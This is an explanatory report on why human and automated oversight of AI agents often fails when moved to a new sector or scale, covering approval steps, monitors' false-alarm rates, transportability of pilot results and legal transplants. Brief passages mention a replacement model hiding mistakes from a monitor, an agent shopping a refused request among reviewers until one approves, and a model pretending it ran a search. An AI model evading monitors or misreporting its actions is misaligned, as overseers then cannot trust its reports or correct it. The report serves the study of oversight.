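# Why oversight of AI agents often has to be redesigned for a new sector or a larger scale

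## What an oversight design is and what changes when it moves

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools or machines, often many in a row, to complete a task. A system that logs in to a hotel's website and cancels a booking is an agent in this sense, but a chatbot that only explains how to cancel is not. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no widely accepted definition. OpenAI emphasizes independent work on a user's behalf, while Anthropic emphasizes that a language model directs its own process and its use of tools. The ability to act matters most for oversight, because a wrong cancellation takes effect at once, while a wrong answer from a chatbot usually does harm only when somebody relies on it.

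An oversight design is the people, rules and technical checks that an organisation uses to catch and correct an AI agent's harmful actions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system. An oversight design also includes checks that run without a person.

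In this report, an oversight design's setting means the sector, task, users, institutions and scale in which it operates. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has a near equivalent, "deployment environment". Transfer means using an oversight design in a setting other than the one in which it was developed or tested. The first setting is often a pilot, a small deployment that an organisation runs to learn whether a system and its oversight work.

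An oversight design depends on facts about its setting. For example, requiring a manager to approve each payment works only if the manager has time to read the requests. Such facts are operating assumptions, and they rarely appear in the written description of the design because they were already true in the first setting.

### The common designs

An approval prompt is a request that a person allow one specific action before the agent takes it. For example, a coding assistant might ask before it deletes a folder. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, study these prompts as "runtime permission requests" and list running commands, modifying files and reaching external resources among the actions that call for them. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who instead approves a high-level plan in advance cannot catch an error in a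 low-level detail, such as a wrong account number in the ninth step.

Other designs leave the agent alone until it needs help. For example, a delivery robot that meets a closed pavement stops and asks a remote operator for a route. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) describes five roles for the user (operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer) and treats the choice among them as the developer's. On that view, a developer can choose to keep even a very capable agent under close supervision.

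A monitor is an automated check, often itself an AI model, that flags or blocks an agent's inputs or actions. A simple example is a filter that holds back any outgoing email containing a card number. Three numbers describe how well a monitor or a human reviewer works. Suppose a monitor checks 1,000 refunds, of which 10 are wrong. The base rate, the share of all actions that are harmful, is 1 percent. If the monitor stops 8 of the 10, its catch rate, the share of harmful actions that it stops, is 80 percent. If it also holds up 99 of the 990 correct refunds, its false alarm rate, the share of harmless actions that it flags or blocks, is 10 percent. All three numbers depend partly on which cases come in. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases on which developers built or tested a monitor and those it checks in use.

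Restricted permissions deny an agent the means to take a harmful action, so nobody has to notice the action for them to work. An AI office assistant, for example, might be able to read a calendar but not send invitations. Security engineers call this least privilege. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which researchers, companies and governments wrote together, extends the idea to agents by saying that permissions should cover the minimum needed for the current task and change as the task changes. Somebody therefore has to know what the task requires, which is easier for a narrow task than for an open-ended one.

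An audit is a formal review of whether a system or organisation conforms to its standards, policies or procedures. An accountant might audit an agent by taking a hundred of last month's payments from its log and checking them against company policy, which requires a log complete enough to reconstruct what the agent did. Under licensing, a public authority permits an organisation to operate on stated conditions and can withdraw the permission. A transport regulator, for example, might let a company run driverless taxis in one city but not on its motorways. Incident reporting means documenting and sharing cases in which a system failed or somebody misused it. A clinic that notifies a regulator after a scheduling agent cancels a week of appointments gives other clinics a chance to avoid the same failure. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) collects 487 such records from many sources. In 380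 of them the agent itself took the action, and the rest include cases in which a person acted on its output.

Most organisations combine these designs, and a single agent may work under several of them. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes how the software company Dayos did this for an agent that handles internal IT support requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60 percent of requests, such as password resets, go through without an engineer, though the person who asked confirms the result and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30 percent, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer approves the repair. The agent takes no part in the last 10 percent,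 which include security changes.

Before relying on a combination like this, an organisation may write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. It may also choose staged expansion, which means enlarging the deployment in steps and meeting set conditions before each one. Both practices tie permission to a particular setting, so the organisation has to decide what counts as a new one.

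### Four quantities in deployment scale

In a deployment of agents, "scale" covers at least four quantities that can change separately.

The simplest change is in the number of actions per day. In the week after Christmas, a shop's agent may process ten times its usual number of refunds, so anyone who reads every request has ten times as much to read, even though the kinds of customer and the short task are the same.

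The number of agents running at once can change even when the total amount of work does not. A warehouse might make 300 deliveries a day with 3 robots, then spread the same 300 over 30 robots so that they can all leave at nine o'clock. A network failure at five past nine would then strand all 30 robots, and the one operator on call would receive 30 requests for help. This is a common shock, a single event that makes many agents fail or ask for help at the same time. A staffing plan based on the daily average would not account for it.

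Tasks can also grow longer. A research assistant that used to fetch fifty separate articles a day might instead spend the day on one literature review, taking about as many actions but with later steps building on earlier ones. IMDA gives the example of a supply-chain agent that invents an inventory figure at the start and then orders far too much or too little stock because of it. A reviewer who sees only the final order is unlikely to find the invented figure.

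Finally, the variety of users can grow. If a bank opens an internal agent to the public but caps the number of daily tasks, only the range of people using it and the things they try will increase. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a case in which the users changed. Anthropic's model Claude ran a vending machine in the company's own offices and did the job much better by the second attempt. At the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The two offices differed in other ways, so this one case can't isolate the effect of the new users, but the business had not grown in any ordinary sense.

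### What differs between sectors

An oversight design can stop working in a new sector even when all four quantities stay the same. The first difference to look for is whether anyone can undo the agent's actions. An agent can rebook a meeting it scheduled at the wrong hour, but it cannot take back an email to a client. IMDA adds that some actions, such as a sale, create further obligations as soon as they happen. Checking afterwards may be enough when mistakes are easy to reverse, but otherwise the check has to come before the action.

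Sectors also differ in how soon errors become apparent. People notice a double-booked room when two groups arrive, while a security flaw in software can go unnoticed until an attacker finds it. Audits and incident reports work only if somebody eventually recognises the errors, which depends on who is able to judge. Almost any shopper can tell whether a refund is the right amount, but few patients can judge a dose of medicine.

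Liability affects how people in an oversight design behave. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) discusses the legal scholar Fink's warning that a human overseer may become a "liability sponge", a person who absorbs the blame for failures they could not realistically have prevented. Such an employee may reject anything doubtful, or approve everything and hope nothing goes wrong. When an outside vendor supplies the agent, the organisation responsible for its mistakes may also know little about how it works.

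An oversight design may also depend on institutions in its original sector without mentioning them. Aviation has accident investigators and a habit of reporting near misses, and medicine has professional licences. Online retail has few equivalents, so a design moved there may lose support it relied on. Moving from retail to medicine can also cause problems, because medicine imposes duties that a shop never had to plan for. For AI agents, some of this support is missing in every sector. According to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), no standard yet exists for reporting their security incidents.

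### One refund agent in three settings

In an invented example, an online shop pilots an AI refund agent with its ten customer-service employees. The agent reads a complaint, looks up the order and proposes a refund, and a manager must approve the payment. The manager knows the products well and reviews 40 proposals a day, spending two minutes on each, or 80 minutes in all. Occasionally she approves a refund that is too small, and the shop corrects it when the customer complains.

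The shop then makes the agent a national service, with 20,000 proposals a day. At two minutes each, reading them would take about 667 hours, or a full working day for more than 80 people. The shop appoints six managers, who have less than nine seconds for each proposal even if they work eight hours without a break. This breaks the operating assumption that the reviewer has time to read each request. Most of the rest still holds, since the managers can recognise a wrong refund and the shop can correct one.

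Next a hospital pharmacy adopts the agent, with the same approval step, to handle medicines that the wards send back unused. The agent proposes a credit to the ward's budget and returns the item to stock. There are again only 40 proposals a day, and a pharmacist takes the manager's place with two minutes for each, so the reviewer now has both time and expertise. One day a ward returns a vial of insulin that has stood on a warm windowsill. The vial looks normal, and the screen shows only its name, ward and expiry date, so the pharmacist approves the proposal. The insulin has lost strength, the next patient's blood sugar rises, and the staff attribute this to the illness.

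The shop manager did not have to catch every mistake, because customers complained about the ones that got through and the shop corrected them. In the pharmacy, we cannot assume that a mistake the reviewer misses will be noticed and can be undone.

| | Ten-person pilot | National service | Hospital pharmacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals per day | 40 | 20,000 | 40 |
| Reading time for each | 2 minutes | under 9 seconds | 2 minutes |
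| Can anyone undo a mistake? | yes | yes | not after the patient has had the dose |
| When does it show? | when the customer complains | when the customer complains | late, and it may pass for illness |
| Who can judge it? | a shop manager | a shop manager | a pharmacist who has the storage history |
| Who may be liable? | the shop | the shop | the hospital, the pharmacist or the supplier |
| Which institutions exist? | consumer law, payment disputes | consumer law, payment disputes | professional licensing, medicines regulation |

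So the two cases need different remedies. More reviewers would help the national service, as would prompting them only for large refunds. The pharmacy could double its staff and still miss the vial. It needs a temperature record, or a rule that refrigerated medicines never go back into stock.

### Failures that look like failures of transfer

A failure of transfer occurs when an oversight design that worked in one setting works worse in another because an operating assumption no longer holds. A good record in the pilot followed by a bad one after the move can also have three other explanations.

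A design that fails after a move may never have worked. Suppose the shop's manager approved all 40 proposals a day without reading them, but the pilot's record was spotless because the agent happened to make no serious mistakes. When the national service then paid out wrong refunds, the move would seem to have broken the approval step, although its catch rate had been close to zero from the beginning. The shop could have found this out by slipping deliberately wrong proposals into the pilot and counting how many the manager stopped.

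A sound design may also have been carried out badly. Perhaps the plan for the national service called for 80 reviewers and the shop hired six, or an engineer forgot to switch on the spending limit. Comparing the written plan with what actually ran will usually show whether this happened, but a shortage of reviewers can be hard to classify. It is a failure of execution if the shop could have hired them and did not. If no town has enough qualified people to hire, it is a failure of transfer, because the design assumed they would be available.

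The last possibility is that the AI model itself has changed. Months often pass between a pilot and an expansion, and a vendor may replace the model in the meantime. The new model may make different mistakes, or hide them better from a monitor tuned to the old one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* advises model developers to signal material changes, such as further training, so that deployers can verify the agent's credentials again. The shop could run the new model under the pilot's original conditions to separate the effects of the new model from those of the new setting. Without such a test, even an improvement is hard to explain. Gardhouse and colleagues report that between the two vending-machine runs in its own offices, Anthropic improved the models and also added better oversight tools, including a second agent acting as chief executive. The better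 result therefore doesn't show how much the oversight contributed.

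## Theory: when a result from one setting holds in another

Suppose a pilot shows that reviewers stop 56 percent of an agent's harmful actions. An organisation needs a reason to think that figure will hold elsewhere before relying on it there. Every experiment raises the same problem, and researchers mostly discuss it by listing what might go wrong. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) complain that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", and they work out which assumptions would justify applying a result in a new setting.

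They call a result transportable if someone can calculate the effect in a new setting from an experiment in the old one and ordinary observation in the new one. In their simplest example, researchers run a randomised trial of a treatment in Los Angeles and estimate its effect in each age group. New Yorkers are older on average, so the overall Los Angeles result may be wrong for them. But if people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the researchers can average the Los Angeles results again, this time using New York's ages:

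`P*(y|do(x)) = Σz P(y|do(x),z) P*(z)`

P stands for probabilities in Los Angeles and P* for probabilities in New York. The treatment is x, the outcome is y and the age group is z. The notation do(x) means that somebody assigns the treatment, as in an experiment. This matters because people who choose a treatment for themselves may differ from those who don't. For each age group, the formula multiplies the chance of the outcome among treated people in Los Angeles by the share of New Yorkers in that group, then adds the results across all age groups (Σz).

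Demographers have used this kind of weighting for more than a century, and Pearl and Bareinboim specified when it is valid. The chance of the outcome at each value of z must be the same in both settings, and the treatment must not change z.

### A change in the mix of prompts

In an invented example, a software company pilots a coding agent that needs approval for each risky command. Reviewers catch 60 percent of the harmful actions among the first 20 prompts of a session and 20 percent after that. Experimenters have measured declines over a session, but the numbers here are made up. In this example, x is the approval step, y is a reviewer stopping a harmful action, and z is whether the prompt comes early or late.

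Sessions in the pilot are short, so 90 percent of the prompts are early ones. The catch rate is 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 20, or 56 percent. In ordinary use after the pilot, a session runs to 100 prompts and only 20 percent are early. The catch rate falls to 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 20, or 28 percent, although the reviewers are as good at each point in a session as they were before. The company could have predicted this from the pilot's two rates and the expected session length.

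This calculation assumes that harmful actions are equally common early and late. Strictly, the weights should be shares of the harmful actions, not of all prompts. If the agent spends an hour on harmless preparation before it touches anything important, most of the harmful actions will come late and the catch rate in production will be below 28 percent.

The choice of z also needs care, because a prompt's position in the session probably stands in for something else, such as tiredness. If the twenty-first prompt came after three hours in the pilot but comes after ten minutes in production, people answering "late" prompts will be in different states of mind in the two settings. Pearl and Bareinboim make this point with an example that replaces age with language skill. Skill has no effect on how people respond to the treatment, but age does, and a New Yorker may be much older or younger than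 someone in Los Angeles with the same skill. The effect at each level of skill can then differ between the cities even though people of the same age respond identically.

Measuring tiredness directly would create a different problem, because the prompts contribute to tiredness. A staff survey taken before the agent arrived would find people more alert than they will be after 80 prompts, so the company's forecast would be too high. The weights have to describe people already working with the prompts. Pearl and Bareinboim derive a separate formula for such cases, which replaces P*(z) with P*(z|x), the distribution of z among people in the new setting who already receive the treatment. The formula also assumes that the settings differ in how strongly x affects z and not in some hidden cause of both.

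### A change in the rates themselves

Suppose a law firm adopts the agent to file documents with courts. Its sessions are as short as the pilot's, with 90 percent of prompts coming early, so the formula again gives a catch rate of 56 percent. But the firm's reviewers catch only 30 percent of harmful actions early in a session and 10 percent later. The true catch rate is 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 10, or 28 percent.

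| | Early prompts | Caught early | Caught late | Overall catch rate | If every prompt were early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 90% | 60% | 20% | 56% | 60% |
| Production | 20% | 60% | 20% | 28% | 60% |
| Law firm | 90% | 30% | 10% | 28% | 30% |

The formula fails at the law firm because it takes only the weights from the new setting. The rates come from the pilot and are wrong for the firm, so better data on the length of its sessions would not help. Production and the law firm have the same overall catch rate, so a manager can't decide what to do from that number alone. Shorter sessions would fix most of the problem in production but almost none of it at the law firm.

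Pearl and Bareinboim represent such differences in a selection diagram. An analyst draws the variables, with arrows from causes to effects, and then adds a square pointing to each variable whose mechanism might differ between the two settings. The square would point to the position of the prompt for the move to production, and to the reviewer's success in catching harm for the law firm. By leaving out a square, the analyst claims that the variable's mechanism is the same in both settings. If every variable has a square, the pilot provides no information about the new setting.

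*Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) gives an example in which adding or removing a single arrow in the causal diagram changes whether a result is transportable. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) reports that the test for transporting a causal effect is both sufficient and necessary, so better mathematics won't help when a result fails it. Someone has to collect different data or defend a stronger assumption.

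### Support factors

The law firm's rates might be half the software company's simply because fewer of its reviewers can see the file that the agent wants to change. Suppose every reviewer at the software company could open that file, but only half of those at the law firm can, and the rest see a one-line summary. If reviewers with the file do as well as those in the pilot and reviewers without it catch nothing, the law firm's average is 30 percent early and 10 percent late.

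The philosopher Nancy Cartwright calls conditions like access to the file support factors. A cause produces its effect only when they are present. Striking a match, for example, lights it only if the match is dry and there is oxygen. In *Knowing what we are talking about* (2013), she argues that a policy's success in one place is evidence about another only if the policy can play the same causal role in both places and a complete set of support factors is present for at least some individuals in the new one.

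An approval step could play a different role at the law firm than at the software company if the software company's agent gives up after a refusal while the law firm's agent sends the request to other reviewers until one accepts it. At the law firm, the step would then delay harmful actions but stop few of them. The support factors must all be present together, because a reviewer who has the file but no time to read it is no better off than one without it. If a design needs three support factors, and each is independently present for 80 percent of reviewers, only about 51 percent have all three. Cartwright requires only that the full set be present for "some" individuals. That would justify expecting the design to help somebody, but forecasting the catch rate requires knowing how many individuals have the full set.

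Experimenters rarely record support factors because a good trial can measure an effect without that information. Suppose the software company had tossed a coin to decide which sessions would run with the approval step. Both groups would have had roughly the same mix of reviewers, so the comparison would have been fair even if nobody knew what the effect depended on. And since all the reviewers had the file, even a careful analysis of the pilot could not have shown that the file mattered.

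A finding can be true and still be the wrong evidence for a decision somewhere else. A blog post from the LSE (2012) gives the example of smaller classes, which raised reading scores in Tennessee but failed in California. In *A Theory of Evidence for Evidence-Based Policy*, Cartwright and Stegenga (2011) set out to give policymakers a guide to predicting whether a policy will work in a particular place. They thought existing schemes, such as the What Works Clearinghouse in the United States, were not comprehensive enough.

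A recorded support factor can become another z in the transport formula. The analyst needs a set of variables that, once held fixed, makes the outcome independent of the differences between the settings. *Transportability without Graphs* (2025) uses the standard name for such a set, "s-admissible". In this example, position in the session and access to the file would together form an s-admissible set. But every reviewer in the pilot had the file, so there is no catch rate for reviewers without it. The software company could have measured that rate by withholding the file from a few reviewers while nothing important was at stake. A pilot that varies conditions is therefore more informative about other settings than one that gives everyone ideal conditions.

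### Borrowed laws and policies

An oversight design also contains rules, and lawyers have argued for centuries about whether rules can move from one society to another. In the eighteenth century Montesquieu wrote that it would be a great coincidence if one nation's laws suited another. In *Legal Transplants*, the legal historian Watson (1974) disputed that law is closely connected to the society in which it operates, arguing that a society's laws do not usually grow out of its own circumstances. In a later chapter, also titled *Legal Transplants*, he writes that law in the western world develops mostly by borrowing. He argues that lawmakers borrow because it saves them the trouble of thinking, even when the resulting law doesn't serve society.

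Watson's history is good evidence that lawmakers adopt foreign rules and keep them, but not that the rules achieve their purpose. Judged by adoption alone, the approval step moved to the law firm without difficulty, since it is in the firm's procedures and every filing goes through it.

In *On Uses and Misuses of Comparative Law*, Kahn-Freund (1974) placed legal rules on a scale between a carburettor, which a mechanic can move from one car to another, and a kidney, which the new body may reject. A rule's position depends mainly on how closely it is tied to the distribution of power in its home country, including the constitution and organised groups such as trade unions. His main example was Britain's Industrial Relations Act 1971, which copied American law by treating agreements between unions and employers as contracts. American agreements were formal documents, usually for a single plant,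 in language that a court could interpret. British agreements were often a stage in nearly continuous bargaining and depended heavily on unwritten custom, so Kahn-Freund expected that the new rules would not take hold.

*Legal Irritants* (Teubner, 1998) argues that a borrowed rule "irritates" the legal system it enters, changing both the rule and the system, rather than simply being accepted or rejected. A European directive had recently brought the principle of "good faith" into British consumer contracts. German judges and professors had built an elaborate system of doctrines on that principle. Teubner predicted that British judges, who reason more from the facts of particular cases, would turn the same words into something quite different.

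He also thought that Kahn-Freund had overrated politics. Some rules have only loose ties to the rest of society and move fairly easily. Others depend closely on the economy, technology or medicine, and will not work in a new place unless that field changes there too.

Teubner's account fits approval steps well. If employees learn that the reviewer takes the blame for anything that gets through, they may check their own requests less carefully. More harmful requests would then reach the reviewer, so a base rate measured before the approval step existed would be out of date. The person drawing a selection diagram can include this response, but only if they anticipate it.

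Political scientists study the same problem as policy transfer, which Dolowitz and Marsh (2000), in *Learning from abroad*, define as using knowledge about policies or institutions in one political setting to develop them in another. Some of this research actively recommends borrowing. Benson and Jordan (2011) describe a strand that promotes it as a remedy for policies that keep failing at home. Dolowitz and Marsh distinguish three ways in which it can go wrong:

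- In uninformed transfer, the borrower knows too little about how the policy works in its original home. The hospital pharmacy with the refund agent would be an example if nobody there knew that the shop relied on customers' complaints.
- In incomplete transfer, the borrower leaves out something that made the policy succeed. Kahn-Freund suggests that Britain took its union registration rules from Australia. There, unions registered in order to take full part in arbitration, but Britain rejected compulsory arbitration, and the British rules did not work.
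- In inappropriate transfer, the borrower pays too little attention to differences between the two settings. The American rules on collective agreements are an example, because British bargaining did not produce the kind of document they assumed.

These categories are easier to apply after a failure than before one. They are still useful because they call for different responses: research, copying the missing part, or choosing another policy.

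Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel memorial prize in economics, opposed the search for one institution that would work everywhere. Her book Governing the Commons (1990) examines fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that many people share and could exhaust. The usual prescriptions were state control or private ownership, but Ostrom described communities that had made their own rules. Some of these arrangements had lasted for centuries, and others had failed. At Alanya in Turkey, fishers drew lots for named fishing spots and moved to the next spot each day. Anyone who took the wrong spot would meet the fisher whose turn it was, so they didn't need an inspector.

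That rule depends on fishing spots that stay in place and on people who have a reason to turn up at them. It would not work for boats that follow shoals across the open sea. Ostrom found that lasting arrangements had few specific rules in common but shared broader features, such as rules suited to local conditions and monitors who were users themselves or answered to them. Oversight of AI agents may be similar. A rule that a manager approves each refund may not suit a hospital, but it is still worth trying to make an agent's mistakes there visible to someone who would suffer from them. The broader principle applies in more places but leaves more of the design to be redone in each. We also can't tell from her case studies how often arrangements with these features succeed.

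### Can a trial teach anything about another setting?

Taken to their extreme, these arguments seem to make trials pointless, because no two settings are the same and a result from one could never be evidence about another. The legal scholar Pierre Legrand comes close to this position. As Teubner describes his view, a rule does not keep its meaning when it moves between legal cultures, so legal transplants are impossible. Teubner objects that Western societies have transferred many institutions quickly and smoothly.

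More generally, under the theory of transportability, only differences that alter the effect matter. The law firm may have older furniture and stricter working hours than the software company, and its reviewers may still catch at least as many harmful actions. Even a clear difference in the data may not matter. In Pearl and Bareinboim's language example, New York and Los Angeles might have the same mix of ages, but New Yorkers might learn the language younger. The Los Angeles result would then apply in New York without adjustment.

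Results can therefore sometimes carry over, but somebody has to know before the move which differences matter, and the data alone can't settle that. If nobody measured age, the figures on language skill would look the same whether New Yorkers were older or had learned the language sooner. The result may need reweighting if they were older, but not if they had learned sooner. *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects* (2016) says the investigator must start with a causal diagram that is valid for both populations. Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that knowing which mechanisms two populations share is more demanding than drawing a diagram for one. *Transportability without Graphs* proposes a Bayesian way to find suitable variables when the diagram is unknown, but no method can weight by a variable that nobody recorded.

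People who work in the new setting may know some of what the analyst is missing. *Randomized Controlled Trials*, by Cowen, Virk and colleagues, found that British educators were more sceptical than policymakers about applying research findings to their own schools. The study doesn't show that the educators could have predicted which programmes would fail, but it suggests asking the law firm's reviewers what they need before copying the approval step.

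Experts have a mixed record at naming the important differences in advance. Montesquieu's list of differences included climate and religion. Kahn-Freund remarked that family law should have been among the hardest kinds of law to move between countries, yet ideas about divorce had spread rapidly. Twenty-four years later, Teubner found Kahn-Freund's own emphasis on politics dated. Each identified real obstacles, but none produced a list that a later borrower could safely treat as complete.

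Before moving an AI agent to a new setting, an organisation can count some of the relevant conditions, including the length of sessions, the time available for each prompt and the number of reviewers who can open the file, but it is much harder to forecast how people will behave once approval becomes routine. A small test in the new setting can check the most doubtful assumption. The law firm could plant 50 harmful filings among early prompts, with a safeguard to keep them from reaching a court. Reviewers would catch about 30 if the pilot's early rate of 60 percent carried over, and about 15 at the firm's true rate of 30 percent. Chance would rarely move either count by more than seven, so 50 filings would be enough to tell the two rates apart. The result would still be too favourable if the reviewers guessed they were being tested, or if the firm ran the test in the first week, before anyone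 had got used to clicking "approve".

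## Calculation: what larger numbers do to oversight

The law firm can plant 50 harmful filings to learn what share its reviewers catch. How many harmful filings they will miss in a year and how long the reading will take depend on how much the agent does. An organisation can work out both before it expands. The worked examples below use illustrative inputs that do not describe any real agent.

### Rare harms and false alarms

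Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful. A monitor catches 90 percent of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones, and a person spends two minutes on each flagged action.

| Illustrative figures per day | Pilot | Full service |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 1,000 | 10 million |
| Harmful actions | 0.1 (one every 10 days) | 1,000 |
| Harms caught | 0.09 | 900 |
| Harms missed | 0.01 (one every 100 days) | 100 |
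| False alarms | about 10 | about 100,000 |
| Time to review alarms | about 20 minutes | about 3,360 hours |

The monitor is equally accurate in both columns. In the pilot, one employee can review the day's alarms in 20 minutes, and the chance that no harmful action gets through in a month is about 74 percent. The full service would need 420 people reading alarms for eight hours a day, and 100 harmful actions would still get through each day.

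Only about one alarm in 112 is real. The share depends on the base rate (b), the catch rate (c) and the false alarm rate (f):

`share of alarms that are real = (b × c) / (b × c + (1 − b) × f)`

The formula doesn't include the number of actions, so the share is just as low in the pilot. The low share causes little trouble there because ten alarms a day are easy to check.

When harm is rare, the false alarm rate matters most. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) considered a small computer network that logs a million records a day, about 20 of them from break-ins. Even a detector that never missed a break-in would need a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Lowering its catch rate to 70 percent would reduce that share only to about 58 percent. In the agent example, a perfect catch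 rate would stop the 100 missed harms, but 99 percent of the alarms would still be false. Axelsson believed that security staff would soon learn to ignore such a system. Experiments on people who approve agents' actions are also relevant to how rarity affects attention.

A false alarm rate of 1 percent is optimistic by current standards. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) reports rates from 12 to 88 percent for recent models tested on flagging decisions that a user ought to hear about. Each rate comes from only 50 samples, and "worth telling the user" is a vaguer target than harm. In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026), between 39.4 and 57.9 percent of the alarms from mainstream monitors concerned safe runs. By the formula above, that share would be higher where unsafe runs are less common than in the test data.

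Test data usually contain far more attacks than ordinary use does. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) found that attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86 percent of the test cases in the evaluations they audited. One of their own detectors would rate a random attacked session as more suspicious than a random normal one about 88 percent of the time. Yet if 2 percent of sessions contained attacks, it would raise 12.2 false alarms for every correct one. The same calculation gives roughly 2,500 false alarms for every correct one if attacks occur in one session in 10,000.

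*StepShield* (2026) shows how much a better monitor can help when harm is more common. In its test set, 8.1 percent of cases involve a rogue agent. About 60 percent of the alarms from a language model acting as judge are real, compared with 8.9 percent for a filter that matches fixed patterns. This is mainly because the judge has a false alarm rate of 5.6 percent, while the filter's is 78 percent. But if only one case in 10,000 involved a rogue agent, only about one in 590 of the judge's alarms would be real.

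Long tasks add to the problem because a monitor that checks every step has more chances to raise a false alarm. If the false alarm rate is 5 percent per step and the alarms are independent, a harmless task of 23 steps has a 69 percent chance of at least one. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) found flags in 59 percent of episodes, compared with the 69 percent or so expected under independence, because flags tended to cluster in the same episodes. An organisation that halted each task at the first flag would still have stopped more than half of the tasks.

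### What a clean pilot proves

Suppose the pilot runs for three days, or 3,000 actions, and no harm occurs. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explains how to find the highest rate of harm that is reasonably compatible with such a record. If each action independently has a probability p of causing harm, the chance that n actions all pass safely is (1 − p)^n. The calculation looks for the p at which a clean record would occur only 5 percent of the time:

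`(1 − p)^n = 0.05`

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

A pilot of 3,000 actions with no harms can't rule out a harm rate as high as 0.1 percent. At 10 million actions a day, that rate would mean 10,000 harms a day. The true number may be far lower.

Eypasch wrote for surgeons who were reporting series of keyhole operations with no major blood vessel injuries. By the rule of three, the highest injury rate consistent with those results was still between 4 in 1,000 and 12 in 100, depending on the series. *Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* describes a hospital that moves low-risk heart patients to beds without continuous monitoring. If the first 100 come to no harm, the risk could still be as high as 3 percent.

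A clean pilot is also poor evidence that the oversight works. At the first example's base rate of one in 10,000, 3,000 actions would pass without harm 74 percent of the time with no monitor and 97 percent of the time with a monitor that catches 90 percent of harms. Showing that missed harms are rarer than one in 100,000 would take 300,000 clean actions, or 300 days at the pilot's pace. Showing that they are rarer than one in 10 million would take 82 years at that pace. The full service would perform the same number of actions in three days, but any missed harm would already have reached its users.

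The monitor's false alarm rate is just as hard to establish. *The First Positive* uses the example of a test for a condition that affects one person in 250,000. If the test's false-positive rate is zero, every positive result is real, but if the rate is one in 13,000, only 4.9 percent are. Yet a trial of 13,000 healthy people would often produce no false positives even at the higher rate.

The company also has to decide in advance when the pilot will end. If it restarts the pilot after every bad result, even an unsafe agent will eventually pass. At a harm rate of 0.1 percent, 20 pilots of 3,000 actions each have a 64 percent chance of producing at least one clean record. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops an upper limit on the chance that the next task will produce a kind of failure nobody has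 seen before. The limit remains valid however often testers check the results and whenever they stop. Because it covers only new kinds of failure, testers can set aside failures they have already fixed. The basic method assumes that the test tasks are drawn independently from the mix of tasks the agent will meet in use, and an extension covers cases where the test mix differs from that mix in known ways.

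The rule of three can be too pessimistic. Medicines regulators require it for some side effects never seen in trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that it can make them look more common than they are. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for using all the available information, because deliberately cautious limits can lead to bad decisions later. Suppose an earlier version of the agent caused one harm in 10,000 actions. Combining the two records gives one in 13,000, or about 770 harms a day in the full service. This estimate is more useful than "up to 10,000" if the earlier actions were comparable. If they came from a different setting, the company also has to justify transferring that result.

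Another approach is to get more information from each test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated how likely each prompt was to produce a dangerous answer, even when the model's actual answer was safe. The highest probabilities rose predictably as the number of prompts grew, so they could extrapolate to larger deployments. Their forecasts of misuse risk at 90,000 prompts, based on 900 prompts, were accurate to within a factor of ten 86 percent of the time. The method assumes that the larger deployment brings more of the same kinds of prompts.

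Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had new OpenAI models answer real conversations from earlier deployments. They acknowledge that a simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Their largest error for GPT-5.4 was predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 of the model using its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, when the actual rate was 35.2. The main reason appears to have been a mismatch between the simulated and real environments, which a larger sample would not have fixed.

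### Why copies of one model weaken the evidence

The rule of three assumes that the 3,000 actions are independent. Suppose the pilot covers 30 kinds of request, each repeated 100 times, and every copy of the model handles each kind the same way. The company has then tested only 30 behaviours, so the rule gives a limit of about 10 percent instead of 0.1 percent. If 100 different employees had handled each kind of request, the repetitions would have revealed some of their different mistakes.

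Real copies vary a little, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Survey statisticians have a standard approximation for observations that come in groups:

`effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)`

Here m is the size of each group and r is the correlation within it. With groups of 100 and a correlation of only 0.1, the 3,000 actions count as about 275 independent ones. The limit becomes 1.1 percent, or about 109,000 harms a day in the full service. The actions may well vary little. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, cite research in which a model's code varied less than the code in its training data.

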